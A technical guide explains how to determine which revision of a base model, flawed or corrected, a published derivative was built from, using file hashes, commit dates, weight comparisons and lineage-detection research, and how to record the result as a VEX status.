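2. Get an identifier for each file. The Hub's programming interface returns a Git identifier for every file, and a SHA-256 hash for those in large-file storage, as the source code of Hugging Face's client library shows. For large files, compare the SHA-256 hashes, because the Git identifier belongs to the pointer file.
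3. List the same identifiers for every commit of the base.
4. For each of the derivative's files, note which base commits contain an identical file.
5. Keep the commits that appear in every list, and remove any published after the derivative's weights.

`git hash-object` computes the Git identifier of a small file on disk. An ordinary SHA-1 program gives a different result because Git adds a short header to the contents before hashing them.

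Suppose a derivative of harbor-7b appeared on 20 April with template T2 and the old configuration. T2 matches C3 to C6, and the old configuration matches C1 to C5. Only C3, C4 and C5 match both, so the builder probably downloaded the files between 16 February and 2 April.

These two matches cut the candidates from six to three but do not show whether the base had the flaw, because C3 contains W1 while C4 and C5 contain W2. If the derivative had T1 instead, only C1 and C2 would remain. That would suggest a flawed base, even though the derivative appeared six weeks after the fix. The upload date alone could not show this.

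In the commit history for Phi-3-mini on Hugging Face, the system-role correction (`300945e`) came first, then a README edit (`2921602`), then the `tokenizer.json` correction (`653ee82`). If a derivative has the file changed by `300945e` but still has the uncorrected `tokenizer.json`, the candidates are `300945e` and `2921602`, assuming no later commit restored the old tokenizer. Both came before the June 2024 re-release, so the match would suggest that the derivative was built from the original weights.

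A file that never changed in the base can't narrow down the revision, because it matches every commit. If a file was edited or re-saved, it may not match any of them. *Delta Tokenizer* lists another 48 repositories whose tokenizer file describes the same tokenizer as a reference file but isn't byte-identical to it. The investigator can load both files and compare their contents, so that differences in spacing or the order of entries don't affect the result.

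Configuration files are especially likely to differ. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), 68 structural keys survived in the configurations of all the models studied, while certain types of reuse removed 2,405 generic keys. A derivative's `config.json` may therefore fail an exact match even when its builder started from the revision being compared. The investigator can still compare the one setting that changed between revisions, which for harbor-7b is the maximum input length. The structural keys are less useful because they rarely change between revisions.

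### Why a match dates the file and not necessarily the weights

A builder can copy the small files and the weights at different times. Someone who fine-tuned harbor-7b from C2 may have replaced the template with T2 in April, after reading about the missing end-of-turn marker. If an investigator looks only at the current files, T2 seems to rule out C1 and C2, even though the weights came from C2. Checking the files at the commit that added the derivative's weights avoids this mistake if the builder replaced the template in a later commit. If the builder replaced it before the first upload, the repository has no trace of the old one.

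Conversely, a builder may start from the corrected weights but keep the old template, T1, because an existing application depends on its format. The template then wrongly suggests the old weights. Several matching files are better evidence than one, but a builder could still have copied them all from the same old folder and taken the weights from elsewhere.

A matching file also doesn't prove which model a derivative came from. *Delta Tokenizer* reports that the tokenizer file of Qwen3-8B appears unchanged in 79 other public repositories, and that three of the models that use it are from NVIDIA. The investigator needs other evidence of which model is the base before using the file to choose among that model's revisions.

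File hashes may not identify a revision if they leave out the weights. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a study of plagiarism detection, ran experiments on three local models without specifying a revision. To make the copies easier to check, it lists SHA-256 hashes of the configuration and tokenizer files and of `model.safetensors.index.json`, which records the tensors and the weight file that holds each one, but it does not list hashes of the weight files themselves. If a developer retrained a model and kept the same tensor names, sizes and file layout, the index would stay the same. The listed hashes could then match both the old and the new weights, and only comparing the weights could tell them apart.

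### Library versions and training logs

The configuration may also contain the version of the Transformers library that saved it. Ajibode and colleagues found configuration files with details of the base in 98% of the models they studied, and they mention library versions among the other information in these files. If a derivative's configuration lists a version released on 1 April, someone saved the file on or after that date, or shortly before it with a development version of the library. The builder may still have downloaded the base in February and updated the library before saving.

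An old library version doesn't set a latest date for the file, since people can use an old library for years. If the builder copied the whole configuration from the base, the version is no evidence about the derivative, because the base's developer saved the file. The version is more useful for checking other dates. A commit dated January can't contain a file saved by a library version released that April, so either the commit date or the recorded version must be wrong.

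Training logs can give a better bound than the upload date. TensorBoard, which plots training progress, puts the start time in the names of its log files. If a file's name begins with `events.out.tfevents.1772107200`, the run started at 12:00 UTC on 26 February 2026. If that run produced the published derivative of harbor-7b, the builder had the base weights by then and could not have used C4, even if the derivative appeared in April. The investigator should check that the log belongs to the published weights, because a builder may leave the log of an abandoned run in the repository and publish the result of a later one.

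Other files may also help. In the forum thread *How to Determine the Exact Date a Model Was Used*, a user wants to know when an application first used a certain model. The user points out that the application's first commit may be too early, since its developers could have added the model later. One reply suggests checking the commit history, the list of required libraries and the automated build logs, or asking the developer. It is also worth asking the builder of a model derivative early, because they may still have the download cache or the training script.

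### Which dates the Hub sets itself

Each Git commit has an author date, for when someone first made the change, and a committer date, for when someone last created or rewrote the commit. Both normally come from the computer's clock, but whoever makes the commit can set them to any time. A builder could do this to make a derivative look older, and a wrong clock would also produce wrong dates.

The Hub offers several dates, which have different sources:

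| Date | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `created_at` of the repository | When someone created the repository | The Hub |
| Commit date after a `git push` | When someone made the commit | The uploader's computer or the uploader |
| Commit date after an upload through the Hub's Python library | When the Hub made the commit | Probably the Hub |
| `last_modified` of the repository | Date of the last commit | Probably the same source as the commit date |
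| `last_commit` date of a file | Date of the last commit that changed the file | Probably the same source as the commit date |

Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* defines the repository and commit dates but does not specify whose clock sets the commit dates. The third row is an inference from how the library works. Its upload functions send files over the web without using Git on the builder's computer, and their documented parameters include a commit message but no date, so the Hub would have to supply the date.

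An investigator can test this in an empty repository by pushing one Git commit with a false date from 2020, making one upload through the library, and then checking which fields contain the false date and which the real one. The result would only apply to the Hub as it works on the day of the test.

A "verified" label on a commit doesn't prove that its date is correct either. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who can upload to a repository but doesn't check that the named author wrote the commit. A valid signature protects the date from later changes, but the signer could have entered a false date before signing.

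Obviously wrong dates seem to be rare in software repositories. *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022) examined about 54 million commits and found almost 50,000 (0.09%) dated before November 1990, when the first version of CVS, an older version-control system, came out. More than 80,000 commits were dated earlier than one of their parents, which is impossible if both dates are right. Many of these errors came from automated tools. The counts do not include plausible but false dates, such as 5 March instead of 15 March, and they come from source code, so the rate for model repositories may be different.

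A model commit's date can also be checked against its parents' dates. A commit contains its parents' hashes, so it must be newer than they are, whatever its date. If a derivative's weight commit is dated 5 March but its parent is dated 12 March, the investigator shouldn't use 5 March as evidence that the derivative predates C4.

### Creation dates and rewritten histories

A repository's creation date can mislead because the Hub lets a builder create an empty repository and add files later. If someone creates one on 1 March and uploads weights on 20 March, the derivative appears from `created_at` to predate the fix, although its builder may have used W2. The date to use is that of the commit that added the weights. Hugging Face began storing creation dates only on 2 March 2022, so `created_at` is never earlier than that, even for older repositories.

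Using `last_modified` causes the opposite error. If the builder uploaded the weights on 5 March and corrected a README typo in June, `last_modified` gives a June date. The derivative would then seem to postdate the fix, and the investigator would lose good evidence that its base was flawed.

Rewriting a Git history can change commit dates as well as hashes. When programmers rebase a branch, Git re-creates its commits on top of a new starting point. Andreina and colleagues explain that rebasing keeps each commit's author date but sets its committer date to the time of the rebase. Many commits with nearly identical committer dates and widely spread author dates are therefore a sign of a rebase.

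Squashing the base's history can make a fix look newer than it is. The Hub's Python library has a function for this, which one reply in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes as a power-user method for reducing the number of commits. If example-lab squashed harbor-7b on 1 May and the remaining commit had that date, a derivative built from W2 and published on 25 March would seem to predate the corrected weights, and the investigator would wrongly place its base in the affected range. If a derivative's owner squashes its history instead, the derivative's weights seem newer than they are, and the investigator may lose the evidence that they predate the fix.

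A record kept outside the repository can reveal such changes. Andreina and colleagues recovered the dates of rewritten commits from GitHub's event data and a public archive of it. Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* describes webhooks, automatic messages that report changes to Hub repositories in real time. Someone who subscribed to harbor-7b's changes in January would have an independent record of when C4 arrived, but a subscription started after the fix can't recover its date.

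*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) copied the histories of 63,182 model repositories from the Hub on 15 and 16 August 2022. If a commit in that copy is missing from the same repository today, someone has since rewritten or replaced the history. The collection takes up about 20 GB compressed, far too little to include the weights of so many models, but Git histories normally include the pointer files with the weight hashes. Models published after August 2022 need a more recent copy.

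## Identifying the revision from the weights

Dates and copied files can leave candidate commits with different weights. For the derivative of harbor-7b that appeared on 20 April with template T2 and the old configuration, the candidates are C3, which has the flawed weights W1, and C4 and C5, which have the corrected weights W2. An investigator who can download the derivative's weights can compare them with W1 and W2. Each weight revision needs only one download, even if several commits share it, so this comparison takes three downloads of about 14 GB each, including the derivative.

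The best comparison depends on how the builder made the derivative. Merging an adapter or quantizing a model leaves exact traces of the base, while a full fine-tune can change every tensor and leave only a statistical trace. The first three tests below follow from the arithmetic of these operations, not from experiments, so an investigator should try them first on a derivative of known origin. None of the tests works on an unmerged adapter, because its files contain none of the base's weights.

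### Tensors that training left unchanged

Many builders train only part of a model. An adapter usually changes the large matrices in each layer but not the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each piece of text. Builders of models that accept images often keep the image-processing part fixed. If the builder saves the derivative in the base's number format, every tensor the builder didn't train stays bit-for-bit identical to the base's.

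The investigator hashes each tensor in the derivative and in both candidates, then looks for tensors that differ between the candidates:

| Tensor | Hash in W1 | Hash in W2 | Hash in the derivative | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | `a1` | `a1` | `a1` | None, because both candidates match |
| Normalization weights, layer 5 | `b1` | `b2` | `b1` | Matches W1 only |
| Attention matrix, layer 5 | `c1` | `c2` | `c9` | None, because the builder trained it |

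A single match like the one in the second row is strong evidence that the weights descend from W1, because thousands of values are very unlikely to agree by chance. The descent may still run through another derivative. If some tensors match only W1 and others only W2, the builder probably merged models from both revisions.

Many entries in a tensor can stay the same even after the builder trains it. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves a weight by less than half that gap, rounding returns it to its old value when the builder saves the model. The investigator can therefore look at the entries where W1 and W2 differ and count how many of the derivative's values match each candidate. If 600,000 out of a million match W1 and 20,000 match W2, the derivative almost certainly comes from W1.

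### Merged adapters and the rank test

Merging a LoRA adapter of rank *k* can change every entry of a matrix, but the change *BA* has rank at most *k*. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, and every row of *BA* is a combination of the *k* rows of *A*.

Suppose a builder merged such an adapter into W1, and let *V* = *W*₂ − *W*₁ be the developer's change to the same matrix. The investigator subtracts each candidate from the derivative *D*:

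- *D* − *W*₁ = *BA*, which has rank *k* at most.
- *D* − *W*₂ = *BA* − *V*, which has at least the rank of *V* minus *k*.

The second result holds because *V* is the difference between *BA* and *D* − *W*₂, and the rank of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two ranks. Further training of all the weights normally gives *V* close to full rank. If *V* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of full rank and the adapter has rank 8, *D* − *W*₁ has rank at most 8 and *D* − *W*₂ has rank at least 4,088.

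The gap can disappear if the developer also used an adapter to make W2. If *V* has rank 16 and the builder's adapter has rank 8, the difference from W2 may have rank as low as 8, the same as the difference from W1. The test is certain to separate the candidates only if the rank of *V* is more than 2*k*.

When the builder stores the sum in bfloat16, rounding can change an entry near 0.02 by up to 0.00006. These errors follow no simple pattern, so even the difference between the derivative and its true base can have full rank.

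The investigator should therefore look at the singular values of the difference, which measure the strength of each of its independent components. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If rounding errors of this size were random, their largest singular value in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would be about 0.0045. A rank-8 adapter would appear as up to eight values above that level, with the rest below it. If the entries of W2 typically differ from those of W1 by 0.0005 in no particular pattern, the difference from W2 would have thousands of values above that level, up to about 0.064.

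An adapter's changes may be too small to exceed the rounding error. In that case, most weights round back to their original values, and the investigator can count exact matches instead.

Some builders save memory by training an adapter on a quantized base. They may then convert the quantized weights back to 16 bits and merge the adapter into them. In that case, the investigator has to quantize each candidate revision and convert it back to 16 bits in the same way before subtracting it from the derivative, or the quantization error will hide the adapter.

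### Quantized copies

To test a quantized copy, the investigator quantizes each candidate revision with the same tool and settings, then compares the resulting integers with those stored in the copy. If the tool is deterministic, the correct revision will match on every integer.

The wrong candidate also matches in many places. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.237 in W1 becomes 5. The same weight in W2 also becomes 5 if it is 0.241, but becomes 4 if it is 0.222. A change in the base is therefore visible only where it changes the rounded value.

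Even small changes to the weights alter many of the rounded values in a large matrix. With a scale of 0.005 and a typical change of 0.0005, about one entry in ten rounds to a different whole number. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 1.7 million of the 16.8 million entries, so the right candidate would match at 100% of entries and the wrong one at about 90%.

The settings can be hard to recover. Some tools choose a separate scale for each small block of weights, and some adjust the rounding to a sample of text that the builder may not have published. If the settings are slightly different, neither candidate will match fully, but the right one should still match more often. Schwarz could not establish how his 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen 2.5 32B were related. He could have tested the connection this way if he had known how the publisher made the 4-bit version.

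### Full fine-tunes and the nearest candidate

A long fine-tune of all the weights may leave few that exactly match those of any candidate revision. The investigator can then choose the candidate with the smallest distance from the derivative, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all weights.

Let *v* be the developer's change, so that *W*₂ = *W*₁ + *v*, and let *u* be the builder's change, so that *D* = *W*₁ + *u*. The size of a change is written |*u*| or |*v*|. The cosine of the angle θ between *u* and *v* measures how far they point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The squared distances are:

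|*D* − *W*₁|² = |*u*|²

|*D* − *W*₂|² = |*u* − *v*|² = |*u*|² − 2|*u*||*v*| cos θ + |*v*|²

The derivative is nearer to its true base, W1, when the first is smaller than the second. Subtracting |*u*|² from both and dividing by 2|*u*||*v*| gives the condition:

cos θ < |*v*| / (2|*u*|)

If the fine-tune and the fix are the same size, the limit is 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. If the fine-tune is ten times as large as the fix, the limit is 0.05, or about 87 degrees. A fine-tune less than half the size of the fix can't mislead the investigator, because the limit is then above 1.

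The table gives four examples for a derivative of W1, with the size of the fix set to 1:

| Size of the fine-tune | Cosine | Distance to W1 | Distance to W2 | Nearest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.18 | W1 (right) |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.89 | W2 (wrong) |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 10.04 | W1 (right) |
| 10 | 0.08 | 10.00 | 9.97 | W2 (wrong) |

The nearest candidate is wrong when fine-tuning has moved the weights more than halfway from W1 to W2, regardless of how far they moved in other directions. A large fine-tune can do this even if only a small part of its change is towards W2. Suppose example-lab corrected harbor-7b by training it on correct dosing answers, and a hospital fine-tuned W1 on 100,000 medical conversations. Some of the hospital's data would teach the model similar things, so the two changes would partly overlap. The derivative could then be closer to W2,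 and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it was built from the corrected version.

The opposite error is also possible. If a builder starts from W2 and fine-tuning reverses most of the fix, the derivative ends up nearer to W1.

The investigator can reduce both risks by calculating the derivative's position along the line from W1 to W2:

*t* = (*D* − *W*₁) · *v* / |*v*|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The value of *t* is 0 at W1 and 1 at W2, and the boundary for the nearest-candidate rule is 0.5. If the fine-tuning had nothing to do with the fix, *t* should be close to 0 for a derivative of W1 and close to 1 for a derivative of W2. A value of 0.6 should make the investigator suspicious even though W2 is nearer.

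Calculating *t* separately for each matrix also helps. A derivative of W2 with unrelated fine-tuning should have a value near 1 for every matrix, while a derivative of W1 whose fine-tuning partly overlaps with the fix would probably have values that vary between matrices. An equal-weight merge of one derivative from each revision would have values near 0.5.

### How often fine-tunes overlap in practice

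Real models can show how often changes point the same way. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, measured this in order to solve a related problem, which is to find out which of two related models is the parent. Their method uses a third model from the same family, called the witness:

1. Starting from the first model, calculate the change to the second model and the change to the witness, then take the cosine between these two changes.
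2. Do the same starting from the second model.
3. Average the cosines over the model's large matrices. The starting point with the lower average is the parent.

Two fine-tunes of the same parent usually change its weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the cosine between the changes is close to 0 when they are measured from the parent. Measured from the child, both changes include reversing the child's own fine-tuning, so they point partly the same way. If the two fine-tunes are equally large and unrelated, the cosine from the child is about 0.71. The measured averages were 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child.

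The researchers tested 176 language models from 16 families, each with one base model and 7 to 14 fine-tunes. With a single witness, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. Two older methods that compare a single number for each model, such as the overall size of its weights, were right in 76.9% and 74.4% of cases.

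These results also apply to the nearest-candidate rule. The parent, child and witness form a triangle, and the larger angle is opposite the longer side, so the cosine is lower at the parent than at the child exactly when the witness is nearer to the parent. If W1 is the parent, W2 the child and the derivative the witness, this is the condition derived above. So in about 95% of cases, a fine-tune was nearer to its own base than to another model made from that base. The match is approximate because Li and colleagues average over matrices instead of measuring one distance.

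The median cosine over 1,542 combinations was 0.0006, far below the limit of 0.05 for a fine-tune ten times as large as the fix. But in a tenth of the combinations the cosine was at least 0.0247, and in a tenth the witness's change was at least 45 times as large as the child's. At a ratio of 45, the limit is only 0.011. All 73 errors came from combinations whose cosine exceeded the limit.

Some of the errors involved `lhoestq/finetune_smollm2_python`, a model that differs very little from its base. One witness had changed the same base almost 100,000 times as much, so a cosine of 0.0004 was enough to cause an error. The same problem would arise if a developer repaired a flaw with very light training, because the two revisions would be so close together that almost any overlap with a large fine-tune could determine which one is nearer.

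Other errors may come from the labels. Li and colleagues took each model's parent from its model card and repository description, which nobody had checked against the weights. The weight changes in three fine-tunes listed under Qwen2.5-0.5B have cosine similarities of 0.9999 or more, although the models come from different publishers. Independent fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce such similar changes. One explanation is that all three started from an intermediate model that is missing from the labels. If so, the method correctly detected their closeness, and the labels are wrong.

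The labels also name no revision of the base, so fine-tunes of its old and new weights would count as having the same parent.

### Chains, quantized models and pruned models

One experiment by Li and colleagues resembles successive revisions more closely. They trained five base models in three stages, first on exam questions, then conversations, then questions about medical research, and kept the weights after each stage. Given the base model as a starting point, the method put the stages in the right order in all five chains. A developer who keeps training a model and publishes each stage under the same name would create a similar chain.

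An investigator needs to match an outside derivative to one of the stages, which this test doesn't do. The order of a repository's weight revisions is usually known from its commits anyway.

The researchers also tested the method on altered weights by quantizing every model in three families to 8 bits with the same rule and converting the values back. The method was right in 97.0% of single-witness cases, which supports the advice to quantize the candidates the same way as the derivative.

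In another test they quantized only the child, and accuracy rose from 94.0% to 99.25%. It rose because the child's rounding error appears in both changes measured from the child, which makes them more similar and pushes the result towards the right answer. Quantization did not make the models easier to trace in general, and an investigator who uses the derivative as the witness would not have this advantage.

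Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, was more harmful when the researchers pruned all ten GPT-2 fine-tunes but not the base. With 10% of the weights set to zero, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.3%, and with 30% it fell to 17.8%. The pruned models shared an artificial change, which brought them closer to each other than to their base. By the same reasoning, an investigator with a pruned derivative should prune both candidates before comparing them.

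### Lineage trees

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) built 25 small family trees of models in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Most trees have a base model, two fine-tunes of it and four further fine-tunes of those. When they linked the models in each tree by the distance between their weights, they recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent.

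This is useful evidence for the nearest-candidate rule. Each model in the last generation had to be linked to its parent rather than the original base, and those two are related like W2 and W1. The rule also worked in the trees where every fine-tune used a summarization task, which made the changes more likely to overlap. However, the researchers used the same training settings for every model in a tree, so the changes were probably similar in size, which puts the limit near 0.5. The trees don't test the harder case of a small fix followed by a large fine-tune.

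Weight distance was only a side result for Ogawa and colleagues. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, is for models whose weights are unavailable but whose service returns log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the training examples, and models later derived from the fine-tuned model keep part of this increase.

For each possible parent and child, TRACE-Edge measures the average rise from parent to child on each training task. If the pair is real, the rise should be large for one task and close to zero for the others. The score is therefore the largest rise minus the larger of the second-largest rise and the largest fall. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

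With examples from the training data, TRACE-Edge found the right parent for 74.0% of the models, compared with 62.0% for a method that only compares the models' outputs. With similar examples that were not in the training data, the figures fell to 55.8% and 50.7%. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees.

An investigator could use the same idea to look for traces of the training that turned W1 into W2. A derivative of W2 should inherit a higher log-likelihood for the developer's training examples. But the investigator would need those examples. In the study's test for traces of an ancestor's training, the results were right in 91.7% of cases with the actual training examples but only 45.8% with similar ones, which is no better than guessing.

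### Methods that detect a shared family

Other methods test whether two models are related at all. They can help when a derivative's documentation names no base or a re-upload has hidden it. But W1 and W2 are closely related, so these methods should identify a derivative of either as related to both.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) multiplies together the matrices that carry data into and out of each layer, removes a component that all trained models of this type have, and compares what remains across models. Related models score near 1 and independently trained models near 0. The scores separated the two groups perfectly on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models.

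The researchers also compared Llama-2-7B with public models. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995 and Vicuna-7B scored 0.996, while CodeLlama-7B, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. For seven independent models, the text gives an upper limit of 0.00005, but the table lists 0.0004 for one of them. Both values are negligible. The similar scores of the chat model and Vicuna are a bigger problem for identifying a revision, since the score may change very little between two models with the same origin. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent.

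The method has an advantage over simple distances when someone has shuffled the units inside a layer. Shuffling makes the weights look very different from the base's without changing what the model computes. In tests on four public models, it removed more than 93% of the signal from an ordinary cosine comparison but left Thakur and Khoury's score unchanged. If a derivative seems equally far from every candidate although other evidence links it to the base, the investigator should check for shuffling.

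Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, compare answers as well as weights. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent's training started from. This creates a third model meant to represent what the child lost in fine-tuning. A small trained network then checks whether the child's and the third model's answers, taken together, resemble the parent's.

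For language models, the researchers used 300 questions with five answers each. In a family based on Llama-3.1-8B, the method recognized 97% of true pairs and wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs. In one based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rates were 99% and 1%.

Its scores also fall with each generation. For a family of image classifiers, most parents scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57, and unrelated models below 0.2. A derivative of W2 might therefore score higher with W2, its parent, than with W1, its grandparent. An investigator would need enough pairs of known origin to train the small network, as well as the weights from which the base's training began, which developers may not have published.

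A black-box test needs only a model's outputs. The one by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena checks whether two models predict the same next token more often than unrelated models do. When Li and colleagues ran it on their own collection of models, it identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

An investigator could adapt the test by choosing prompts for which W1 and W2 make different predictions, then checking which one the derivative agrees with more often. The prompts should not concern the flaw, because a builder may have removed or reintroduced it. Li and colleagues did not try this. Fine-tuning in the direction of the fix could skew the test, just as it skews a comparison of distances.

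Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' configurations and, if the result is inconclusive, takes five measurements of their weights. In a test on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, it misclassified four, an accuracy of 96.4%. All four errors involved extreme changes, such as reducing a model from 12 layers to four. The tool can also search a database of about 150 base models for the closest relatives of an unknown model.

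According to Cisco, the tool's first stage can classify two models as related before loading any weights if their architectures are identical. Two weight revisions from one repository normally have the same architecture, so the tool could classify a derivative as related to both without examining how they differ. The later measurements are not designed to distinguish revisions either. Cisco chose several of them because they stay stable during fine-tuning, and those may also barely change between W1 and W2.

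### What the tests covered

The published evaluations used model families, parent models and unrelated models. None of the experiments described here tested which of several weight revisions in one repository an outside derivative came from.

| Method | Test set | Result | Closest case to successive revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap (Li and colleagues) | 176 language models in 16 families | 95.3% of parents identified with one witness | Five chains of three training stages |
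| Weight distance (Ogawa and colleagues) | 25 trees | Every link found, without its direction | Parents and grandparents in one tree |
| TRACE-Edge (Ogawa and colleagues) | The same 25 trees | 74.0% of parents with training examples, 55.8% with similar ones | Parents and grandparents in one tree |
| Layer comparison (Thakur and Khoury) | 97 pairs of small models | Related and unrelated pairs fully separated | None |
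| Weights and answers (Shang and colleagues) | Language models from two families, plus image models | 97% and 99% of true language-model pairs | Parents, grandparents and great-grandparents |
| Black-box test (run by Li and colleagues) | 160 true and 2,400 unrelated pairs | 146 true pairs found, one false alarm | None |
| Model Provenance Kit (Cisco) | 111 pairs | 107 classified correctly | None |

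For their image-generator tests, Shang and colleagues also used 30 "distinct versions" of Stable Diffusion v2 from the Hub as parents. These could include successive revisions, but they could equally be variants by different publishers.

The success rates in the table therefore don't measure the chance of identifying the right revision. Researchers could measure that chance with a model like Phi-3-mini, whose model card gives the commit hash of the original weights. They would fine-tune the original and the June 2024 weights on the same datasets, with small and large amounts of training, and count how often each method identified the true base. Some of the datasets should resemble the developer's additional training data, because overlap with that data is the most likely cause of errors.

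An investigator can do a smaller version of this for a single case. If the derivative's training data is public, they can fine-tune W1 and W2 on it to produce two models of known origin, then check whether the chosen test distinguishes them before trusting it on the derivative.

### When the old weights are missing

All these comparisons work best with a copy of every candidate. If the owner has removed the old revision, it may survive in a re-upload or someone's download cache.

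The exact tests can still rule out a candidate when only one is available. Suppose W1 is lost and a derivative is known to be a merged rank-8 adapter. If its difference from W2 has thousands of singular values above the rounding level, its base was not W2. The base was probably W1, unless there was a third weight revision or an intermediate model. The nearest-candidate rule doesn't work here because it needs at least two distances to compare. A full fine-tune may be far from W2 because it came from W1 or because its builder trained it for a long time.

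Old derivatives can partly replace lost weights. A merged adapter published before the fix still contains every W1 tensor that the adapter did not change, and the investigator can hash those tensors.

Full fine-tunes are useful in larger numbers because their weights can be averaged. If their changes are equally large and unrelated, the average of *n* fine-tunes has an error of |*u*|/√*n*. The average of 25 fine-tunes of W1 would therefore be five times closer to W1 than any one of them. Li and colleagues measured low cosines, which suggest this could work, but they did not test it. The investigator would also need upload dates showing that all 25 predate the fix.

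### Fixes outside the weights

Comparing weights cannot show whether a builder had a fix that changed only the chat template, the tokenizer or the configuration. A derivative of harbor-7b that matches W1 perfectly could come from C2 or C3, whose templates differ.

The investigator has to examine the derivative's own files for these flaws. A fine-tune also has to be run with the corrected template to check where its answers stop, because training with the faulty template may have affected its weights.

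## Deciding whether a derivative predates or postdates a fix

Dates, copied files and weight comparisons can point to different revisions of the same base model. When they do, an investigator has to know which to believe and reach an answer that the derivative's users can act on.

### Evidence in order of strength

This table lists the evidence from strongest to weakest. The order is based on a judgement about how each kind can fail, because nobody has compared their error rates.

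| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors, quantized values or a low-rank difference that fit only one weight revision | Old or new weights | The weights may have come through another derivative or a merge |
| Weights uploaded before anyone could have had the fix | Old weights | The date may be false, or the owner may have rewritten the history |
| A recorded commit hash that fits the dates and copied files | The exact revision | The builder may have recorded one revision and used another |
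| A much smaller weight distance to one revision | Old or new weights | The fine-tuning may overlap with the fix |
| A statement such as "uses the June update" | Old or new weights | The builder may not have checked |
| Copied templates and configuration files | When the builder copied them | The weights may be older or newer |
| An upload date after the fix | Only a probability | Builders can publish long after downloading |
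| The base's name | Nothing about the revision | Readers may assume it means the current version |

Only a record, a statement or a weight comparison can show that a derivative has the new weights.

When two pieces of evidence disagree, the investigator should follow the stronger one and look for the cause of the disagreement. Suppose a builder recorded commit C5 of harbor-7b, which has the corrected weights W2, but several of the derivative's tensors match only the flawed W1. The tensors are stronger evidence than the recorded commit, so the derivative has the old weights. The builder probably trained from an old folder and later copied the hash from the website.

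### The four VEX statuses

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable way to state whether a known flaw affects a product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from a working group supported by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, allows four statuses. A statement can identify the product by commit, hash or date range, so it can cover a single revision of a derivative.

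| Status | CISA's definition | What the author must add | Evidence needed for a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw does not affect the product, and users need not do anything | A reason from a fixed list, or an explanation | The base predates the flaw, the derivative lacks the faulty component, or it passes the advisory's test |
| Affected | The flaw affects the product, and the author recommends action | The recommended action | The base is in the affected range, and the derivative is an exact copy or fails the test |
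| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing more | Every remaining candidate has the fix, or the builder made one, and the derivative passes the test |
| Under investigation | Nobody has declared a final status yet | Nothing more, but an update should follow | Flawed and corrected candidates both remain, or nobody has run the test |

VEX has no default status, so a derivative without a statement has no status. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) warns users not to read a missing statement as a lack of risk, or to assume that a component's status applies to the product that contains it. The second warning also applies to a base model and its fine-tunes.

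The fixed list of reasons only partly suits models. CISA's guide to these reasons, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), includes "inline mitigations already exist" for products with built-in protection that users cannot disable. A builder who adds a filter to an open-weight model can't use this reason, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

### The procedure

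1. Find the component at fault. If it is the chat template or another small file, examine the derivative's own copy, and test the behaviour of a fine-tune as well.
2. List the affected and corrected revisions of that component, with their file hashes and any known re-uploads.
3. Choose one revision of the derivative and find the commit that added its weights.
4. Read the recorded base revision, if there is one. Check that the commit exists, that it is older than the derivative's weights, and that the copied files fit.
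5. Rule out candidates by date and by copied files. If the rest are all flawed or all corrected, go to step 7.
6. Compare the derivative's weights with one copy of each remaining weight revision.
7. Run the advisory's test on the derivative, unless it is an exact copy of the base.
8. Assign a status to that revision of the derivative and publish the evidence with it.

For the derivative of harbor-7b that appeared on 20 April, step 5 left C3, C4 and C5. Suppose its normalization weights match only W1 in step 6. That leaves C3, so the builder downloaded the base between 16 February and 10 March. If the derivative gives dangerous doses in the test, its status is "affected", and the recommended action might be to repeat the fine-tuning on C5.

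VEX has an optional field for notes on how the author determined the status, which is a good place for this evidence. Besides the builder, CISA lists researchers, auditors and, for unmaintained open-source projects, community members as possible authors. It recommends starting with "under investigation" when a flaw becomes public, then updating the statement. An author who checks again and finds no change can update just the date.

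### Hard cases

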